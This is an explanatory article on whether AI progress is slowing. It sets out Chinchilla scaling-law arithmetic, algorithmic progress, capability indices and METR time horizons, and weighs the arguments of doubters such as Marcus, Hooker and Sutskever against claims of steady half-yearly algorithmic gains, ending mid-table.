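# Is AI progress slowing? Returns to scaling, half-yearly algorithmic gains, and the delay between research and release

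## What drives AI progress and how its speed is measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) runs on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones, called frontier models. The computation used to train a frontier language model has grown roughly ten-thousandfold since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Observers disagree about how much further growth will improve the models. Some think progress is slowing, others that it is steady, and since late 2025 a growing number have argued that it is speeding up. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what to measure, because a trend can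 level off on one measure while rising on another.

### From raw text to a finished model

Developers build a frontier model in stages, and the first and broadest is pretraining. The model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software feeds it text split into tokens (words or parts of words), compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet work as an assistant.

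Everything after that is post-training. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use RL to teach a model to write code, solve science problems and behave helpfully. They also use it to make reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. After training, each answer the model gives also takes computation.

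Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in November 2026 that pretraining is the fundamental stage, creating latent abilities that RL, prompting and other methods then draw out. As he says, this is a simplification, and the line between the stages can blur. In the same post, he concedes that written-out reasoning drastically increases capability without improving the model's score at predicting text.

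AI progress can come from four sources: training compute, data, algorithms and inference compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, because developers use more chips, run them for longer and buy better ones. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which multiply to roughly fivefold. Data matters in both quantity and quality. Algorithms include everything about how the training works. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer, and a model that reasons for ten minutes can solve problems it cannot solve in ten seconds.

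These contributions are hard to separate after the fact. Epoch AI notes that more inference compute, heavier use of RL and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months of 2024, around when capabilities began improving faster. Only pretraining has a well-tested formula linking inputs to results.

### The scaling law and its diminishing returns

That formula is a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that predicts how well a model will do from its size and its data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that performance improves with size along a smooth curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted this equation to the results:

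$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain whether the next word will be "sofa" or "couch". The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these penalties are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values are $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28.

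Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $C = 6ND$ operations, since each parameter needs roughly two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to learn from it. For a given amount of compute $C$, there is a best split between a bigger model and more text. With that split, both penalties shrink in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, which is $C^{-0.154}$ with the published exponents. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore leaves $10^{-0.154}$, or about 70%, of the reducible loss (the part above $E$), a cut of about 30%.

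Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Starting from that budget, and assuming the best split each time, the formula gives the following:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's budget | 0.240 | 1.930 | |
| 10 times as much | 0.169 | 1.859 | 0.071 |
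| 100 times as much | 0.118 | 1.808 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.083 | 1.773 | 0.035 |

Each equal reduction in loss requires a much larger increase in compute than the last. The first drop of 0.071 takes a tenfold increase, the second a further 36-fold increase, and the third a further increase of about 6,000-fold. No amount of compute can produce a fourth, because too little reducible loss remains. The scaling law implied these diminishing returns from the start, so they were not a surprise that emerged after 2022, and developers knew about them when they spent billions on larger runs.

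The shape of the curve has held up under reanalysis, but the exact numbers are less certain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the equation fitted them poorly. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding the exponents made the fit worse. The corrected exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, with $E$ at 1.82. With these values, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of about 90.

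The law is best read as a historical baseline. It describes the methods and data of 2022, and a 2026 training run need not follow the same curve. Researchers still use the procedure, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how hard such curves are to estimate, calls "widely used". But developers often deliberately depart from the split it recommends, about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users will train a smaller model on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

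### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

The scaling law holds methods fixed, and methods change. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance, through better methods or better data. If a new technique reaches the old result with a third of the compute, it is as if the developer had tripled its stock of chips. Researchers express this as effective compute:

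$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic multiplier}$$

Chinchilla clearly outperformed its predecessor, Gopher, on a wide range of tests with about the same training compute, mostly because its developers divided that compute better between parameters and training tokens. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, against Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Under the published formula, a developer using the best split could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute, an algorithmic multiplier of about four. With the exponents corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, the multiplier is only about two. This sensitivity to modest changes in the fitted curve is one reason estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much.

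The two factors multiply, so modest gains in each can combine into a large one. Suppose compute grows fivefold in a year and better algorithms contribute a factor of three, a figure chosen only for illustration. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold, which under the published law cuts reducible loss by 34%, compared with 22% from the extra chips alone. This calculation assumes that a technique saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one, which may not be true.

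### Three yardsticks

Loss is the oldest of the common measures and the closest to the training process. Developers test the model on text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 1 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

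Loss never saturates the way an exam does, and it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, Kaplan, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't account for the RL stage. Two companies' figures also can't be compared directly, because each company uses its own test text. No one knows how low loss can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach that limit, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That would make a flattening curve misleading, but it is a conjecture that isn't covered by the scaling law.

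A straight line on a chart of loss against time means that loss falls by the same amount each year. By the arithmetic above, each drop requires multiplying effective compute by a larger factor than the last. If effective compute grew by the same factor every year, the line would flatten.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models instead. Any single benchmark, or standard test, eventually becomes useless for comparison because the best models all score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that have taken several of them to work out which tests are harder. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability $c$, and each benchmark a difficulty $d$ and a slope $s$, which says how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models:

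$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, with a range of uncertainty for each model. It then sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method and used it to estimate algorithmic progress and look for sudden accelerations.

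If ECI scores rise in a straight line, the odds of success on a given benchmark multiply by the same factor each year, though the factor differs between benchmarks. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope of 0.21, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds about 19-fold. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same gain multiplies them about threefold. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Even treating the distance from 130 to 140 as equal to the distance from 140 to 150 assumes that every benchmark follows this S-shaped curve.

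METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed the third measure, the time horizon, to be easier to picture. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on each task six times, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

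A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much faster. Its success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, like new hires, so an experienced employee would often be quicker.

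METR's chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and a gain of two hours one year is followed by a gain of sixteen the next. The same progress can therefore look steady on the ECI and sharply accelerating on a chart with a linear axis in hours.

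The measured speed of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, though the models had not changed. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because the set had too few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since moved to new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

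### What "slowing" can mean

The claim that AI progress is slowing can refer to gains per unit of input, gains per year or gains in usefulness. People regularly offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

Take the gain per unit of input and the gain per year. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose that training compute also keeps growing fivefold a year, and count the starting level of compute as 1:

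| Year | Compute at year's end | Compute added | ECI points gained | Points per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 14 | 0.14 |

Each added unit of compute yields 25 times less in the third year than in the first, but the yearly gain stays the same. The example ignores algorithms, which also contribute to the 14 points, but including them would not change the pattern. A reader could correctly report steeply diminishing returns from the last column or steady progress from the column before it.

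A stricter version of the complaint is that each tenfold rise in compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before. The scaling law predicts this for loss, but the yearly pace could still hold if effective compute grew ever faster. For example, a tenfold rise one year and a 36-fold rise the next would give two equal drops in loss. Yearly progress can also slow without any worsening of returns. If each doubling of compute still gave the gain shown in the table, but compute only doubled every year, the yearly gain would fall from 14 points to 6.

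Usefulness is harder to measure than test performance, because it depends on what people need done and how reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out multi-step work on a computer, completed real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than the benchmark charts imply. If so, test scores could keep improving at the same yearly rate while usefulness improves more slowly.

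Those who believe progress is slowing argue that each further increase in training compute improves models less. Caputo (2025) summed up this worry early on, remarking in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Those who believe the pace is steady reply that better algorithms and data arrive every few months and their gains multiply, and that a year with little visible progress mostly reflects the delay before new methods reach released models. The newest group believes that AI now does enough of the research to speed it up. They cite recent data such as the loss of OpenAI's base models, which Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found to be falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

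## The case that returns to scaling are running out

Doubts about scaling spread from outside critics to the industry in November 2024, when several news organizations reported that the largest new training runs had disappointed the companies paying for them. Doubters' arguments have varied since then, but most are about how much each extra unit of compute improves a model. Few of the doubters making these arguments say that yearly progress will slow. The main exception is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models.

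### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI intended a model code-named Orion to succeed GPT-4. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Orion beat earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. According to Bloomberg, an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was also falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic was behind schedule with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its current family. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article, collected these reports and added that Anthropic's website no longer promised Opus for "later this year".

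The companies denied there was a slowdown. A spokesperson said Anthropic had seen no deviation from scaling laws, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall". Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, pointed out that people on all sides had interests at stake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company would have "failed deeply" if it could not produce more powerful models. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, now said gains from bigger models had plateaued, but he had just founded a company with less computing power than its rivals.

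OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many observers found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in August. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, from January 2026, says that it scored only slightly higher on benchmarks than its predecessor and that many users liked talking to it less.

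OpenAI did not scale up pretraining to make GPT-5, which people often cite as proof that scaling failed. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's reception is therefore evidence about OpenAI's other methods in 2025, mainly RL and longer reasoning, and doesn't show what a much larger pretraining run would have produced.

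Confidence soon recovered somewhat with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found rapid improvement in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics in 2025, but also reported growing doubts about how reliable the benchmarks are. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs from real software projects, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). The best ECI score has also kept rising steadily.

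### What a disappointing run can show

Orion may have disappointed in any of several ways. Its loss may have fallen less than the scaling law predicted. The loss may have fallen as predicted without the model gaining the abilities people expected. Or the model may have been about as good as anyone should have predicted, but OpenAI's staff had hoped for more.

Marcus told Booth that companies had treated their formulas as mathematical laws, and that the new systems were not performing as the formulas predicted. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, thought after talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic that many had expected a model that could already write a PhD thesis.

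The scaling law makes Sevilla's reading more plausible. GPT-4 used about a hundred times the compute of GPT-3, and Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, put the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 at roughly tenfold. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a tenfold increase right after a hundredfold one lowers the loss by only 29% as much as the hundredfold step did. The formula therefore predicted a far smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and even a perfect training run would have disappointed anyone who expected the same leap again.

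Something may still have gone wrong with Orion's run, because OpenAI's record of pretraining loss has a flat stretch before its steep fall in 2026. But the 2024 press reports compared Orion with expectations, not with a published curve, so we can't tell from them whether the scaling law had broken.

Defenders of scaling also reply that companies held back their largest models because of cost. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reported in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and scaled as expected. By this account, Anthropic used it internally to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge that model's answers during training. This is believable given Anthropic's prices, which were $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that can transfer most of a large model's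 ability into a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one.

Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI, at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. Serving users took 44% of the company's compute, by another estimate. The run and serving users together would have left almost nothing for experiments to improve the next model.

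Understanding AI accepted much of the SemiAnalysis account but doubted that cost was the only explanation. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for the strongest version of its reasoning model o1, so some customers would clearly pay a lot for a better model. A company with a dramatically better large model would have offered it at a high price.

GPT-4.5 was close to a test of this, and the bigger model was good, but not good enough to justify the chips it needed. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens for it, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Within two months the company announced GPT-4.1, which it said was much cheaper and similar or better on many tasks. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer platform in July 2025.

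The cost argument explains why so few very large models appeared, but it doesn't refute the claim of diminishing returns, because a model that costs five times as much to run and is only somewhat better is an example of them. It does show that the limit depends on prices and the supply of chips, both of which change. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in 2025 that pretraining "isn't dead". He thought companies would return to it once the easy gains from reasoning had been used up.

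Grok 4 may be better evidence for the pessimists than Orion, because the public could use it. xAI pretrained it on more data than any previous model, according to Transformer, but assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result that its competitors reached with better algorithms. If he is right, extra compute improves models much less when a company's methods lag behind, and Grok 4's results don't show what the same compute would have achieved with the best methods of 2025.

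### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led research at the AI company Cohere, has made the most detailed case against relying on size. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she observed that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. To check whether these were exceptions, she plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. More and more of the large models scored below the best model with under 13 billion parameters.

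Hooker also offers an explanation for why making a model larger is an inefficient way to improve it. Training minimizes a model's average error, so the model learns common patterns early and needs far more capacity or training time for rare ones. A much larger network therefore improves mostly on rare cases, which are a small part of the data. She concludes that the design of today's networks limits what scaling can achieve, and that the next big gain in efficiency will probably need a different architecture. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Performance on actual tasks often doesn't follow a similarly smooth curve.

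The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the usual approximation, Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama 3 8B about a fifth of that. The 2022 formula predicts a reducible loss of 0.19 for Falcon and 0.26 for Llama 3 8B, so with equally good data and methods Falcon should have clearly outperformed the smaller model. Meta's data and training methods presumably more than made up the difference. BLOOM is a weaker example, because its developers trained it on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the ratio the formula recommends.

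These pairs compare an older large model with a newer small one, so they don't isolate the effect of size. Meta also trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using the same methods and the same 15 trillion tokens as the 8-billion version. The larger model scored 82.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and the smaller one scored 68.4%, so size still helped a good deal when the methods were the same.

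For this reason, people who think progress is steady use the same evidence. Hooker found that the best scores among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. The models had not grown, so the gain came from better data and training, which these people call algorithmic progress. Hooker would accept this, since she writes that better methods determine how much a unit of compute achieves, and that this rate matters most for the pace of progress. Her argument is specifically about the gains per unit of input from making models larger.

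Some of the small models' success also depends on large ones. Hooker's list of techniques includes distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on text generated by a larger "teacher". If Anthropic did use Claude 3.5 Opus to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the smaller model's strong results were partly a return on the larger model's training run. If developers stopped building large models, small ones might improve more slowly.

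Hooker now has a commercial interest in the question. Her start-up, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million to build cheaper models that keep learning while in use (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). She told Kahn that most labs would not quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture". Her claim is hard to check because the leading companies rarely publish parameter counts.

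*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, argues from the scaling law that diminishing returns will make the performance of models with small budgets converge on that of the best ones. Suppose that one developer has Chinchilla's compute budget and another has a thousand times as much. Under the 2022 formula, their reducible losses are 0.240 and 0.083, a gap of 0.157. If better methods make both developers' compute a hundred times more effective, the losses fall to 0.118 and 0.041, and the gap roughly halves to 0.077. From then on, the leader can't be more than 0.118 ahead, however much it spends, because reducible loss cannot fall below zero.

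The calculation assumes that the smaller developer gets the same methods, which is doubtful when companies keep them secret, and that equal differences in loss matter equally. If Pachocki is right that small reductions near the floor bring large gains in intelligence, the leader could pull further ahead in ability while its lead in loss shrank. Stanford HAI found that the gap between the top models narrowed in 2025, but those models come from companies that can all afford enormous training runs. The MIT argument is about returns to compute and who benefits from them, and the trailing developer in the example improves a great deal.

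### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever's change of mind carried weight because he had been perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supply of training data was "still quite good". By December 2024 he was saying that pretraining as the field knew it would "unquestionably end", partly because the stock of human text is limited.

He gave the fullest version in a second interview with Patel in November 2025. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divided recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. These labels are loose, since in 2024 he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling.

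He reasons that training runs are already so large that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to turn money into better models. Now, he thinks, they need new ideas, above all about generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar situations. He believes that models are much worse at this than people, and that high test scores hide the weakness. His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains. The AI Index reports a similar case from 2026, in which a leading model read an analog clock correctly only about half the time.

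Within days of the interview, Sutskever corrected the many readers who had taken it as a forecast that progress would stall. The Decoder (2025) reported his clarification that scaling current technology would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. His claims about returns to scale and about the kind of ability today's methods can produce do not imply smaller yearly gains.

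The first claim is difficult to test. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen steeply since early 2026, which seems to count against the view that pretraining was finished, but would fit an age of research if most of the fall came from new methods. The second claim has no agreed test, because Sutskever has not said publicly what the missing ingredient is or how he would measure it.

### Doubts about what the gains are worth

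Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are well-known skeptics of AI hype, but they did not join the pessimists in 2024. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, they wrote that it was premature to conclude that model scaling was over. They thought the sudden reversal by Sutskever and other insiders mainly showed that industry forecasts deserve little trust. They expected that letting models reason for longer could bring rapid but uneven gains, with the most progress where answers are easy to check.

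They mainly doubted usefulness, arguing that better models translate only weakly into economic effects because companies must first build products and people must learn to use them. The evidence since then is mixed. By 2026, generative AI had reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, but the share of businesses using AI agents was still in single digits in nearly every department. Widespread chatbot use and little agent use are roughly what one would expect if adoption lags behind ability.

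The most prominent recent statement of the case comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, from November 2026, credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but says that the approach is running into limits of data and compute and that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to drive the next phase. Hooker was one of the panel's 12 members, so the report is not entirely independent support for her view.

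Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's 12 conclusions. In the last, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented. It adds that the next five years should be just as surprising if that pace continues. The panel worries about AI's usefulness, saying that AI "is not yet paying its way", but its conclusions don't support the view that yearly progress is slowing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more concerned about the shift to reasoning, and in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) he expected the boost from scaling to weaken.

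### Predictions of a wall

Marcus has been more willing than the others to say that progress itself would stop. In 2022, he warned that there might not be enough compute in the world for scaling to succeed. He cited a draft paper's calculation that mastering BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, by scaling alone would take more than a quarter of the electricity the United States used that year. By early 2025, models were doing so well on the hardest part of BIG-bench that Google researchers built a more difficult replacement.

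He returned to the theme after the Orion reports, telling Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck." OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?*, a repost of an essay from the same month, makes the narrower complaint that the industry had promised data, parameters and compute would predict performance with reasonable precision, and was now retreating from that promise. The criticism is fair, because a company that moves from larger pretraining runs to longer reasoning and still speaks of "scaling laws" is relying on a new and less tested relationship.

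Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarizes the argument Marcus made after GPT-5 by comparing generations of models. Anyone could see the leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, he argued, but detecting the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes careful measurement. METR's measurements show that this step was large, with a time horizon of a few minutes for GPT-4 and more than two hours for GPT-5. OpenAI had also released several models between the two, so users saw the improvement in small steps, and most of them compared GPT-5 with the model they had been using the week before.

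Other forecasts from the period were more limited. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted in 2025 that growth in training compute would soon slow, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see results before paying for the next one. The main predictions have fared as follows:

| Prediction | Made | Position in December 2026 |
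|---|---|---|
| Marcus, quoted by Booth: progress is stuck | November 2024 | Failed. Test scores rose quickly in 2025, and the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen faster in 2026. |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: longer reasoning will bring fast but uneven gains | December 2024 | Held so far. Coding and mathematics improved rapidly, while some simple tasks still defeat leading models. |
| Epoch AI: training compute will soon grow more slowly | 2025 | Unclear. Growth has averaged fivefold a year since 2020, but a long average can hide a recent change. |
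| You, in Transformer: no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027 | 2025 | Hard to check, because companies rarely publish their training compute. |
| Sutskever: scaling will not stall, but something important will be missing | November 2025 | The first half has held. The second has no agreed test. |

Marcus's forecast failed because he inferred the end of progress from disappointing large runs. That follows only if developers have no other way to improve their models, and OpenAI had already shown another way with o1-preview, released two months before the Orion reports. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Booth at the time that each tenfold increase in scale requires different innovations, and that this need not slow overall progress.

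It does make progress depend on finding those innovations in time. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees "a clear possibility" that the field will meet an unforeseen difficulty and fail to solve it quickly, although he considers a stall unlikely.

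## The case that every six months brings new algorithmic gains

Progress can survive weaker returns to compute if researchers keep finding better methods, and many people who train models think they do. Stated as an argument, with a period attached, their view runs as follows:

1. Any recent half-year contains several independent improvements in architecture, optimization, data or training method.
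2. The gains from these improvements multiply.
3. Researchers have not run out of improvements to find.
4. Released models show an improvement only after a delay.

If all four hold, a period in which released models don't improve is weak evidence of a slowdown, because better methods may exist that no released model uses yet.

No single author has argued this case in full, so this section reconstructs the six-month version from several people's statements. Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, comes closest to a complete statement. Skarupke's *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026) reviews two years of changes and finds that almost every detail of a language model improved while the basic design stayed the same. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the pretraining of MAI-Thinking-1 as a series of tested improvements to architecture and data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,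 touched on the delay between research and release when he said that GPT-5.5 capped two years of research, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

### Amodei's shifting cost curve

Amodei was writing just after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had nearly matched American models at a much lower reported cost. He wanted to show that this was no reason to loosen US export controls on chips, so he had a motive to make the result look ordinary.

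In Amodei's example of a scaling curve, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A new method with a "compute multiplier" of 2 halves the cost of reaching each score, so a model that solves 40% costs $5 million. Amodei says that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and once in a while very large ones of about 10. Companies then spend the savings on training a smarter model rather than a cheaper one.

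He guessed that these shifts amounted to about 4x a year by early 2025. A model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier, should therefore have been three to four times cheaper to train. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be about a factor of two behind on the curve, so even an eightfold lower cost would have been normal. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $5.6 million, and Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions, so by his reckoning DeepSeek was on trend at best. As Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress, the DeepSeek figure covers only the final run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments.

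It isn't clear whether the 4x includes gains from better hardware. Amodei contrasts it with a rate of 1.68x a year from a study his team published in 2020, apparently OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which mainly measured image recognition. He says the older figure leaves out hardware, and he counts new chips among the things that shift the curve. He also told ChinaTalk that the 4x was a yearly fall in cost. If the 4x includes cheaper chips, multiplying it by the growth in physical compute counts the chips twice. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar range from 1.3x to 1.5x. Dividing the 4x by that gain would leave roughly 2.7x to 3.1x a year for algorithms.

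Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects further double counting. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he imagines a company that runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, they spend longer waiting for one another, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. The company could record this recovery as a multiplier of 1.5, but anyone tracking its compute has already counted the new chips. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. Still, published figures fit his example. A reply to him, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that all used 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no steady rise.

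### What the rates compound to

People often cite two other rates alongside Amodei's. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated about 3x a year, but based this on the cost of running finished models, not training them. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in that cost.

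The half-yearly rate is the square root of the yearly rate, and halving every 8 months gives $2^{6/8}$, or 1.68x, per half-year. The 2020 study's rate is half as fast, so it gives the same 1.68x over a whole year. The last column assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Per half-year | Five years, algorithms alone | Five years, with more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
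| 4x a year | 2.00x | 1,024x | 3,200,000x |
| 3x a year | 1.73x | 243x | 760,000x |
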